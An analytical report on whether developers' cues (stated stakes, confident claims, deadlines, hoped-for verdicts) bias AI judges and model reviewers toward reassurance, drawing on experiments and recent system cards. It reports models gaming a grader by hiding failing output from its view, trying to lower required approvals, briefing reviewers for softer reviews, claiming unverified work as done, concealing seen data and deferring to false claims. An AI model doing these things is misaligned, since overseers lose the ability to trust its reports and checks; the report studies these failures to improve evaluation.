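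The 72 comparisons leave out MT-Bench, where the flag rate fell in 13 comparisons, rose in 14 and stayed the same in 3. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer incorrect answers under every cue but more refusals. These results are hard to interpret because "unsafe" is an odd label for a refusal to answer an ordinary question. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the MT-Bench results cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses in each condition, even though the paper reports a verdict for every judgment.

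The stakes study had no control prompt with an irrelevant note of similar length, which it needed because judges can be sensitive to any change in a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges reworded versions of the same requests and, on all four tasks, found less agreement than when the judges repeated the original. The notes added in the stakes study also mentioned a monitoring programme, an audit or a deployment decision. The leniency could therefore be a response to the stated consequence, to the official setting, or just to the extra text.

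It is also unclear how often the lenient verdicts were wrong. The incorrect responses came from models prompted to write subtly harmful answers, and Gupta and colleagues did not filter them, so a judge that passed a fairly harmless paragraph about cleaning products may have been right. They describe this group as ambiguous, which may partly explain why verdicts on it were sensitive to the cues. *SLMJury* (2026) gave judges a "lenient" persona with instructions to award partial credit and overlook minor errors. Llama-3.1-8B started accepting wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible, and its accuracy fell by about 10%. But the accuracy of the best judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, varied by less than 1% across all six personas. A good judge can apparently ignore even explicit instructions to be lenient when it can check whether the answer is right.

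The stakes study used three open-weight models as judges. By 2026 they were well behind the most capable models, so the study can't show how the newest models would respond to the same sentences.

### Does the reasoning mention the stakes?

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched that text for mentions of the consequences, using keywords such as "retrain", "permanently", "millions of users" and "my verdict will". They report no matches in the 4,560 judgments under the three cues, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias.

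It is puzzling that the keyword search found no matches at all. Such a search can miss paraphrases, but this one included the ordinary words "production" and "consequence", which would probably appear somewhere in thousands of passages about harmful requests. The detailed tables also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. Someone should check that the search ran on the full reasoning text before relying on its result. If it did, the result would add to the evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer.

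### Confident claims about the work

Nobody seems to have tested whether a developer's general confidence in a model ("this is our most reliable model yet") makes a judge more lenient toward it. The nearest evidence is about confident claims that a particular piece of work is good, and some of it comes from tests of recent models as judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks that included database changes, file organisation, web research and software fixes. The judges could run code, query the databases and inspect the files, and automatic checks provided the correct verdicts.

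Each judge assessed each piece of work three times without a cue, and its majority verdict counted as its neutral answer. The researchers then ran the judge three more times with a note in the system prompt that contradicted that answer. The note said a domain expert had already reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict.

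| Judge | Correct "fail" became "pass" | Correct "pass" became "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 10% |

A confident false assurance made Claude Opus 4.7 approve a quarter of the failed work that it would otherwise have caught. Negative notes were even more effective on four of the five datasets. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software fixes that makes up about half of the items. When that dataset is excluded, all four judges were easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. This suggests that judges defer to whatever a credible source asserts, rather than generally preferring lenient verdicts.

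In one example, an assurance led the judge to investigate less and give less weight to what it found. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a cue, the judge made 30 tool calls, counted the rows in the real tables, and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading that the work was definitely complete, it made only 11 calls and scored the work 95. It noticed that the data looked like a sample but called this a minor concern without checking the real tables.

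The two Claude judges' harmful changes usually came from reversing a correct conclusion rather than from skipping checks. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models classify these changes, and it attributed 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's to "over-trust", in which the judge investigated much as before and reached the correct conclusion, then reversed it. In one case, Sonnet confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records, then gave the work a failing verdict and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the panel's labels cover changes in both directions and Opus 4.7 was itself on the panel.

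These judges openly mentioned the cue, whereas DeepSeek-R1-32B apparently never mentioned the stakes. An expert's opinion may be easier to cite because it looks like a legitimate reason for a verdict.

An expert's disagreement is sometimes a legitimate reason to change a verdict. The judges were right only 71% to 76% of the time without a cue, so a competent expert who had examined the same work might well know better. But because every note contradicted the judge's own verdict, the imaginary expert was wrong whenever the judge had been right. Its accuracy over all the items was about 24% to 30%, and the judges had no information about how unreliable it was. This excuses some of the deference in uncertain cases, but not reversing a verdict after counting all 200 records.

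### How the strength and source of a claim matter

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed work, a list of possible kinds of fault, and a note claiming that the work showed those faults. The model marked 62% of the faults it had not marked without the note when the note said an automated checker had found that the work was "definitely" showing them. The share was 41% for "likely", 35% for "appearing to" and 22% for "possibly".

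The figure also varied with the source of the note. It was 80% when the note cited a domain expert, 62% when it named no source and 38% when it cited another language model. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of equal length, so most of the effect came from the claim. The stakes study lacked this kind of control.

All of these comparisons used claims that faults were present. It seems likely that "definitely fine" would reassure a judge more than "probably fine", but the experiment didn't test that.

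Weak claims had some effect too. In a separate test, the judges were given a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent might have failed, or might have succeeded. These remarks overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident expert's claims. Some of that 11% is probably ordinary variation between runs, which majority voting reduces but does not remove.

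"We expect this to be fine" falls between these two cues. It is less tentative than the skimmed remark, but the developer doesn't claim that anyone has checked. The developer also has an interest in the result, which should make a judge more sceptical.

### Reputation and past scores

A model's name or track record can also make a judge more confident in it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put false names on the work of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and had the same three models evaluate it. In one comparison, Claude's work scored 60% under its own name and 18% when labelled as Gemini's. Gemini gave ChatGPT's work its highest score, 61%, when it was labelled as Claude's.

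Names had less effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where they barely changed judges' preference for their own medical answers. Judges weren't told in either study that anyone was confident in the model. A name could affect a verdict through the named model's reputation, the judge's bias toward its own model family, or both.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a track record. It compared judges that saw only the text, judges that were also told it was a revision, and judges that were told this along with an attempt number and a previous score. In GPT-4.1, and to some extent in Llama-3.2-3B, the added information seemed to shift the probabilities of different scores, but the shift didn't closely follow how high the previous score was. If that holds for other judges, mentioning that an earlier version was reviewed could affect the next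 review even if the earlier score was unremarkable.

### Deadlines

No experiment seems to have tested whether adding a deadline to a request for a verdict makes the judge more lenient. Research on related situations suggests that a deadline would affect a model differently from a person.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which reviewers under time pressure may inspect changes hastily, miss defects or leave some changes unreviewed. But as *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) points out, a sentence about time pressure does not shorten the time a language model takes to process a request. The sentence can affect the model only through its meaning, which may lead a model that reasons at length to reason less.

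Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested whether models respond to a hurried user. They gave six models 2,017 questions on common sense, mathematics and science, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The models gave the hurried user shorter answers without losing accuracy. That is mildly encouraging, but a shorter review of a test report has to leave something out, even though a short answer to a mathematics problem can be complete. If the model omits the weaknesses it identifies with least confidence, the review will be more lenient even if everything in it is true.

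Unlike a launch date mentioned in a prompt, an enforced time limit restricts how long a model can take to answer. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to accept or reject a proposed action before a clock ran out. With 60 seconds, longer reasoning had a clear advantage over a fast mode (0.123 on the study's measure of value). With 2.1 seconds, the advantage almost vanished (0.005), mainly because only 54.5% of the reasoned answers arrived in time.

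Urgent wording can still change what models do. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate under a deadline. Reminding them at every turn that the deadline was approaching led to more deals than showing them the exact time remaining. Urgency is a good reason to settle in a negotiation. A model that responded to it the same way when reviewing work would approve more readily, but nobody has shown that models do this.

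Other experiments test how models behave under pressure but don't ask them for verdicts. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents access to dangerous tools and tests whether they use them as pressure increases, for example as a deadline gets closer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives coding agents tasks they can't complete honestly and checks whether they cheat, in some cases after a threat of shutdown. In preliminary tests in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents more likely to violate a user's explicit requirements while still producing plans that looked workable. An agent in these tests is trying to finish its own task, whereas a reviewer can finish on time whether or not it reports a fault.

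A launch date probably affects a reviewer mostly by implying which answer the developer wants. The best evidence comes from the code study, where a sentence about keeping development running smoothly lowered bug detection without mentioning a date or asking the reviewer to hurry, presumably because it implied that finding a bug would be inconvenient. If so, "we launch on Friday" should have more effect than "please send your review by Friday", even though only the second gives the reviewer a deadline.

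## How do developers already use models to assess new models, and what cues do those requests carry?

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes Claude Mythos Preview's review of the alignment assessment and the request that prompted the review. Outsiders can therefore see which cues Anthropic gave when it asked a model to check the assessment before launch.

Mythos Preview's task was to compare a near-final draft with the staff's discussions of the assessment. It could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which contained most of those discussions, and it could direct subagents, which are separate copies of a model that do part of a job and report back. A favourable verdict therefore means that the draft matches what staff were saying, not that Opus 4.8 is safe, because a draft that repeated an over-optimistic view inside the company would also pass.

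### The cues in one request

The table lists the parts of the request that show what Anthropic wanted. The last column is an inference, because nobody has measured the effect of any of these cues on this task.

| Part of the request | What the reviewer learns from it | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would like the section to be "broadly accurate" | Which verdict would be welcome | Approval |
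| The draft is near-final | Large changes would now be inconvenient | Approval |
| Look for high-level points, not typos or minor mistakes | How big a fault must be to deserve a mention | Fewer faults reported |
| Competitive secrets, details that help misuse and unsubstantiated claims should stay out | Acceptable reasons for a gap in the draft | Excusing omissions |
| Write a short opinion that Anthropic can publish | Who will read the review | Brevity and a milder tone |
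| Access to staff discussions | The evidence, mixed with the staff's own hopes and worries | Unclear |
| Say whether the draft misrepresents anything, leaves out important concerns or falls short in another way | Faults are worth reporting | Criticism |
| Anthropic prefers transparency and does not want to publish anything false or importantly misleading | A harsh verdict would also be welcome | Criticism |

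Anthropic's wish for a "broadly accurate" section gives the reviewer a standard it needs, but also reveals the hoped-for verdict. Mythos Preview's reply called the assessment "broadly accurate and candid". It may have repeated the phrase just to answer the question directly. Still, Anthropic could have given the standard without saying which verdict it hoped for.

The instruction to ignore minor mistakes is a reasonable use of a reviewer's time and openly sets a decision threshold, but it can leave real errors uncaught. In the published assessment, Anthropic describes a fall from 27.6% to 3.7% in misleading summaries of coding work as five-fold, when it is more than seven-fold. The request told the reviewer not to look for this sort of mistake, though it may not have been in the draft that Mythos Preview saw. The mistake makes Opus 4.8 look slightly worse than it is.

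Access to staff discussions is the hardest cue to remove because Mythos Preview had to compare the draft with them, whereas a fingerprint examiner can work without hearing about a confession. People preparing a launch also write about dates and what they hope to find, so Mythos Preview probably had more information about what Anthropic wanted than the printed request contains.

Mythos Preview has picked up on a deadline in at least one review. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, it had also reviewed the previous model's alignment section and pointed out that staff assembled it under time pressure. The review treated the deadline as a weakness of the assessment, although one might fear that a deadline would make a reviewer more lenient. This is a single case, and nobody knows whether the rest of that review would have been harsher without the deadline.

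Anthropic's reasons for leaving things out are all defensible, but a reviewer can also use them to explain gaps it finds. When Mythos Preview later reviewed the assessment of Claude Mythos 5, it noted that competitive sensitivity limited the detail in a few places. It added that, where it could check, the resulting wording did not overstate the model's safety.

The request strongly invites criticism, which makes it far more balanced than "We launch on Friday and expect this to be fine." A reviewer eager to please the requester could do so here by finding a serious problem. Testing whether the two sets of cues cancel out would require comparing reviews produced under different wordings, but each card includes a review produced under only one.

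### What the reviewer wrote back

Anthropic used nearly the same words for its two June 2026 system cards, one covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) and one covering Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos Preview wrote all three reviews in the table.

| Assessment | Changes to the request | Verdict | Criticisms and reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | (first of the three) | Broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements and no omissions in bad faith | No evaluation tests for training-gaming; the draft should connect two pieces of evidence about stopping early; staff should confirm that a claim about late training holds for the released model |
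| Mythos 5 | Model's name and trivial rewording | An honest account of the internal picture | Leaves out some problems fixed during development; withholds some competitive detail; doesn't explain the decisions behind some expected regressions |
| Sonnet 5 | Same wording, followed by a short conversation with a human | A fair summary with no material misrepresentations | Omits a pattern of taking shortcuts around approval; understates the range of regressions in the prose; uses gentler wording than staff did in one place |

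Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped before finishing a task and presented this as a principled limit. Staff had discussed evidence from the model's internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft covered user feedback and this internal evidence separately, and Mythos Preview recommended making the connection clear to readers.

The criticisms are more useful than the verdicts. All three verdicts are favourable, and without an example of an unfavourable verdict, it is hard to know how poor a draft would have to be to get one. The criticisms are specific enough to check. The complaint about training-gaming, for example, can be compared with the published key findings, where Anthropic still states that speculation about graders did not make Opus 4.8's outward behaviour worse. The caveat comes shortly afterwards, in the review and in Anthropic's comment on it, so a reader who stops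 at the key findings will miss it.

Three favourable reviews also count for less than three independent opinions. When Anthropic first asked for the Opus 4.8 review, Mythos Preview found information about its own review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and produced a very similar one. Anthropic then added a note telling it to avoid discussion of earlier reviews and listing places where it might come across them, and repeated the note for the Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 reviews. The note seems to have worked, since the criticisms differ from card to card. But an old favourable review is itself a strong cue, because it shows what kind of review Anthropic was willing to publish. Without Anthropic's disclosure, readers would have taken the repeated review as a separate finding.

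According to longform.social's summary, Mythos Preview's criticisms of the Opus 4.7 draft were more about the strength of the evidence. They included the time pressure, unresolved questions about evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), and less evidence from Anthropic's internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed.

The Mythos 5 review contains the best hint of leniency. Mythos Preview, the reviewer, gave Anthropic a publishable summary and a list of candidate concerns. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but thought its tone slightly warmer than the list seemed to merit. The remark is credible because a developer gains nothing by saying that a favourable review was too favourable. It also fits the distinction between noticing a fault and rating it, since the reviewer noticed enough faults to fill a list but took a softer tone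 in the public summary.

The request for a publishable opinion could explain that, and so could a general habit of politeness. Mythos Preview may also have misunderstood which model it was reviewing. It described the section as an account of "my alignment properties", although the model under review was Mythos 5. A reviewer that thinks a report is about itself might well be kinder to it. A single review isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

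For Sonnet 5, the printed review is a revised version. Mythos Preview originally raised a minor concern that the draft didn't mention two regressions in how Sonnet 5 follows messaging guidelines for suicidal users. Another concern was that the draft said too little about Sonnet 5 leaking confidential information without being asked. Mythos Preview then had a brief conversation with a human about what the section was meant to cover, and neither concern appeared in the revised review, though Anthropic describes both in the caption beneath it. Anthropic has historically treated the first subject as outside this section's scope. Mythos Preview investigated the leaks further and concluded that they were no more common overall than in previous models.

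Both changes may be legitimate, since one followed from information about scope and the other from evidence. The procedure is still worrying, because if a human discusses a review only when it contains unwelcome concerns, unwarranted concerns will be corrected more often than missed ones, even if every withdrawal is justified. Anthropic does not publish the conversation, so readers can't tell how neutral it was.

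The practice has continued. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has a section with the same title, "Claude's review of this assessment".

### Models that read for the staff

By the time a reviewer sees a draft, other models have determined much of what the staff know. The Opus 4.8 assessment drew on over a hundred hours of expert time, but the training review alone covered several hundred thousand transcripts. A hundred hours spent only on those transcripts would allow about a second for each one.

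Claude Opus 4.7 summarised those transcripts, as described earlier. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 for the same job on Mythos 5, and other Claude models on a smaller sample of several tens of thousands for Sonnet 5. The tools summarise recursively, which means that they condense parts of a long record and then condense the resulting summaries. A fault has to survive every round. If a summariser keeps a fault 90% of the time at each level (an invented figure), the chance that it survives three levels is

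$$0.9^3\approx 0.73$$

so a small drop in what a model considers worth mentioning could have a larger effect on what reaches the staff. Researchers read some of the original transcripts as well, which limits the damage.

The summaries do include unflattering findings. In the Sonnet 5 review, staff found a case in which a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and told the model to reply with only the figure. Sonnet 5 had no access to the catalogue and acknowledged in its private reasoning that it was guessing, but it answered $8,400 without a caveat. For Mythos 5, the most notable finding was reasoning that became almost unreadable during long card puzzles. These sections don't include the summariser's instructions, so readers can't tell what cues it received, including any about an approaching launch.

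Models also run the tests. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model invents a situation and probes the new model, and a separate judge model scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit of Mythos 5 included about 2,900 sessions. The investigators were Mythos 5 itself and a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards, and Mythos Preview judged every session. Anthropic found no case where switching investigators would have reversed a significant difference between models. This is good evidence about the investigators, but it can't rule out a lenient judge, because the same model scored both sets of sessions.

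Uniform leniency would do limited harm here, because Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. If every score is half a point too favorable, the comparison stays the same. But the comparison would be biased if something about the newest model, or about the request to judge it, made the judge more lenient toward that model than toward the others.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, one of which is flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight and performed similarly on the other, evasiveness on sensitive political and social topics.

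Developers sometimes use a model's scores to choose which transcripts a person reads. To look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities), Anthropic had Mythos Preview score 780 of Opus 4.8's test transcripts from 0 to 10. A researcher read the five that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. None was a clear problem. Four showed Opus 4.8 weighing up a difficult task, and one contained gibberish. The low cut-offs are a sensible precaution, because a suspicious transcript would go unread only if the grader scored it very low on both measures. Anthropic relied on the grader's scores for the other 775.

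### Tests for the faults that matter in a reviewer

Anthropic tests its models for several habits that would make them poor reviewers. In one test, the model receives or writes a small program and has to report a number calculated from data that contain a trap, such as broken measurements counted as zero. If one of ten thermometers fails and the other nine read 20 degrees, counting the failure as zero lowers the average from 20 to 18. A good analyst would drop the broken reading.

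When models failed, they usually noticed that the calculation was questionable and reported the number anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 did this especially often. Opus 4.8 was the first model never to report a false number, and Anthropic lists this 0% rate among its key findings. Even after $n$ trials without a failure, though, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 3% after 100 trials. Anthropic also calls these tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely.

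The flawed-results test measures whether a model will report a fault it has noticed, as a reviewer must. But Anthropic doesn't describe giving the model any hint of the number the requester wanted. A model could score 0% on this test and still fail to report a weakness to someone who hoped for good news.

The test of coding summaries comes closer to measuring the effect of a hoped-for verdict, because Anthropic varied the request for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others began, "Looks like you did a great job!" Unfortunately, the card gives only combined rates for the two kinds of request, the 3.7% and 27.6% mentioned above for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

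The combined rates limit how large the effect could be. If Anthropic used the two phrasings equally often, the rate under praise can't be more than double the average, so praise could have raised Opus 4.8's omission rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. For Mythos Preview the limit is 55 points, which rules out very little. Anthropic presumably has the data to work out the actual difference.

That gap matters because Mythos Preview was the reviewer, and its record is mixed. It was better than Opus 4.8 at answering technical questions correctly when a user proposed a wrong answer, and at not contradicting its stated beliefs under pressure. So it seems unusually hard to talk out of a correct answer. But it left important problems out of more than a quarter of the coding summaries, and a reviewer's omissions are harder to catch than its wrong answers. In the coding test, the model described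 work presented as its own, so it might omit less when it reviews someone else's draft.

Anthropic reports that wording also affects how candid its models are. In tests on its internal systems, all the Claude models it tried occasionally concealed that they had seen data they were told not to use, and they became less likely to admit it when Anthropic described using that data as "cheating". Mythos 5 was about as dishonest as the others by this measure, although it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models. These models were reporting on their own conduct, but the result shows that a loaded description can still make recent models less forthcoming.

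Anthropic also tests for self-preference. It had a smaller model act as an agent in invented scenarios, and in some of them the agent took an unacceptable action, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The model under test then scored how safely the agent had behaved. Anthropic attributed the same transcripts to Claude in some cases and to another developer's model in others. It also varied whether the grader was told that it was Claude, and whether it could reason before scoring.

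Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference in any of the four combinations. Opus 4.7 had favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by up to 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Mythos Preview's preference was only marginal, according to *Section 4b*. If that result carries over to reviewing a document, Mythos Preview's mistaken belief that it was reviewing itself is unlikely to explain much of the warm tone. It may not carry over, though, because scoring an agent that gave itself extra permissions is much more clear-cut than deciding how warmly to describe a 100-page assessment.

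### When the worker briefs the reviewer

A reviewer often depends on an account of the work, which another model may have written. During its trial use inside Anthropic, Mythos 5 gave an example of how this goes wrong. An engineer had just released a change to a live system and asked the model to monitor it. About six minutes in, Mythos 5 reported that everything looked healthy. An hour later, it said it had seen no reason to switch the change off.

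Mythos 5 had been searching for one type of error while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under a different name. Once the engineer knew there was an incident, Mythos 5 underestimated its size by a factor of 20. It also repeated a subagent's claim that the release had caused an unrelated alert, and missed that the alert came before the release. The engineer caught that mistake by asking whether the claim made sense.

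Anthropic grouped this case with others in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. The group made up 41 of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In another 16, the model wrongly reported work as done or verified. In one of these, it told a user that a reporting tool was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the tool failed as soon as the user tried it.

The excerpt doesn't show that the engineer's hopes affected the report. Its only cue is the request to monitor, and the skipped check is enough to explain the error. Unverified claims can also be alarming. In another session, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw based on a test it had never run. Still, a monitor that checks for one error name and finds nothing will tend to reassure, because its report can't include faults it didn't look for.

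Anthropic used these examples as evidence that Mythos 5 couldn't replace its researchers and engineers, and so stayed below a risk threshold. In that part of the card, finding more mistakes supports the reassuring conclusion. A model judge biased toward the hoped-for verdict would therefore be strict about the quality of the work there and lenient in the alignment assessment. Claude models did the searching in this case too, with instructions to look for issues that were clearly problems and seemed fixable, or mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make.

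Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that AIs sometimes brief their own reviewers in ways that get them softer reviews. He also found that their write-ups mislead reviewers about what they have done. This can happen when an agent asks a subagent to check its finished work, because the agent writes the request and so chooses the cues. It could describe a known failure as an accepted limitation, or ask only about the parts that went well, without saying anything false.

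Greenblatt's observations rest on his personal use of the models, so they show that this happens but not how often. Anthropic's monitoring provides some support. In one session, a second model checked whether Opus 4.8 had finished its task, using only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. If that portion showed failing tests, this grader told Opus 4.8 to continue. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the message, decided that the grader was wrong and worked out how to get past it. It stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a lot of successful output, which would push the earlier failures out of the portion the grader checked.

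Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. They go further than a flattering cue, because the model changed both how the work was described and what the grader could see. A verdict shift is measured with the material held fixed, so it can't capture this kind of influence. In a related case, Mythos 5 tried to record a human as the author of its code, which would have reduced the required approvals from two to one, but a permission check blocked it.

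Subtler influence may be more common. When Mythos 5 considers how a grader might assess it, it puts more emphasis on how well it is following instructions. A reviewer who reads its account then starts with a favourable impression, whether or not the work deserves it.

Greenblatt forecasts that these problems will improve, and Anthropic's figures for coding summaries give that forecast some support. But progress isn't uniform. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

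### Evaluators from one family

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique published on the forum LessWrong, raises a broader objection to this practice, concerning construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The evaluators in the Opus 4.8 assessment come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, which does not mean that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

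A simple calculation shows why shared assumptions matter. Suppose that each of two evaluators misses a certain kind of fault with probability $m$, and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that two evaluators each miss a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time, so the second evaluator adds much less protection than it seems to. Nobody has published the correlation for Anthropic's evaluators.

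The self-preference test can show that a grader treats a Claude transcript and a rival's transcript alike, but it doesn't answer this objection, because a grader that fails to recognise a particular fault will miss it under either name. Likewise, if similar training has made a whole family of models defer to a requester's hopes, a second Claude reviewer's judgment would tend to shift in the same direction as the first's.

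Outsiders provide some protection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, contributed tests to the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 assessments. Mythos Preview noted in its review that the Mythos 5 draft presented the institute's findings in full, including the most critical ones. Anthropic staff also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts for each assessment. However, these checks cover the new model's behaviour, not the report that the model-written review assesses.

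The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI involved a different group of people, but Anthropic still used a Claude model as the judge in its half.

Most of the evidence here comes from Anthropic because it publishes the most detail, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic relies on model judges more than its competitors do. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's much shorter system card for that model stingy by comparison. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions tests and what Google learned from them without giving the results. He finds several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5.

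## Would a developer's cues tilt assessments of a new model toward reassurance?

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a developer's cues tilt assessments of a new model toward reassurance. A direct test would give judges the same evidence about a new model twice, once with a hopeful request and once with a worried one. The two closest studies each cover only part of this. Gupta and colleagues told judges that their scores would affect a model's release, but the judges only labelled single answers as safe or unsafe. Brown and colleagues had judges investigate long records of work, but the records did not concern the safety of a new model, and the cue was a false report from an expert rather than a developer's hope.

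The answer therefore has to be an inference from these and other results, and it needs five premises:

| | Premise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers give such cues when they ask models to assess new models | Good for mild cues, almost none for strong ones |
| 2 | Current models respond to cues of this kind | Good for confident claims and settled choices, weak for hopes and deadlines |
| 3 | The response survives in long technical assessments | Moderate |
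| 4 | It runs toward reassurance | Mixed |
| 5 | Nothing later corrects it | Weak, with little evidence either way |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33% ($0.8^5$).

### The evidence for each premise

Anthropic's published review requests contain cues, though these are mild and come with invitations to criticise. Unpublished requests could be quite different, since a researcher who asks a model to check a result an hour before a meeting probably isn't writing for outside readers. Such requests are likely to become more common. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Anthropic has already had AI agents develop training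 methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy.

Models clearly respond to some cues, including an expert's false report and a user's settled choice. The form of the cue matters too. When Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible faults, telling it in a note that the work contained a fault had far more effect than asking it to check for one. If reassurance works the same way, "we expect this to be fine" could outweigh an equally long request to look for problems, because it is a claim rather than an instruction. This is a guess, because every note in that comparison was about faults.

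In Brown and colleagues' experiment, longer investigations did not prevent the two Claude judges from deferring to the expert's one-sentence note. The note overturned more of their correct verdicts when they took more turns (the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23). For the two open-weight judges, it overturned fewer when they took more turns. These correlations are weak, and the extra investigation may not have caused the deference, since difficult cases probably take more turns and leave a judge less certain.

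The note had the most effect in the system prompt or in a final user message, and roughly half as much in the middle of the record. An optimistic remark in a long staff discussion may therefore have less effect than the same remark in the request.

Long assessments also give a judge more ways to be lenient. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of statistical analysis by language models, distinguishes factual from tonal sycophancy. A judge could report every failure rate correctly and still describe each one as modest.

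The direction of the shift is less clear. In Brown and colleagues' study, cues moved the judges' assessments both ways, and negative cues usually had a larger effect. A tilt toward reassurance would then require developers to give mostly hopeful cues, which is plausible before a launch but undocumented.

Many judges, however, lean toward approval even without a cue. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The most common error for every judge was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which accounted for about two-thirds of all errors. The judges made these errors without a hopeful cue from a requester, and such a cue would push them further in the same direction.

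A judge's written reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its verdict. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), sycophancy hints swayed models' answers 45.5% of the time, and the models acknowledged those hints only 43.6% of the time. Knowing they were being monitored made no clear difference to how openly the models reported hints. Staff, outside testers and users could later catch a fault that a reviewer had played down, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

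### Borderline findings

An assessment's conclusion rarely depends on its clearest findings. If a model deletes users' files in half of all tests, almost any reviewer will report it, whatever the request says. Findings with several possible explanations, such as odd behaviour in a handful of transcripts, are harder to judge.

A shift in threshold should affect these findings most. Suppose the evidence for a fault has strength $\mu$, the judge's threshold is $c$, and the judge's reading of the evidence varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that it reports the fault is

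$$P(\text{report})=\Phi(\mu-c)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the standard normal curve into a probability. If a hopeful cue raises the threshold by 0.3, the judge's chance of reporting a fault right at the old threshold falls from 50% to 38%. For a fault two standard deviations above the old threshold, it falls only from 98% to 96%.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one led all four judges to change more of their verdicts on ambiguous items than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. Nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe. The rubric openly asked for leniency, so the judges were right to follow it. This is some evidence that verdicts on ambiguous items are easier to move, but it doesn't show that a requester's hopes alone would move them.

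Small shifts can have a large effect when a decision depends on a count. Suppose an assessment contains 20 independent borderline findings, and the developer escalates the matter to senior staff if the reviewer flags six or more. If the reviewer flags each finding with probability $p$, the chance of escalation is

$$P(\text{escalate})=\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

The chance of escalation is about 70% at $p=33.1\%$ and about 32% at $p=23.3\%$, so a drop of about ten points on each finding more than halves it.

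Both rates come from a different task, in which DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled subtly harmful answers without and with the release cue. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for findings about a new model, so the example only illustrates how a shift could add up.

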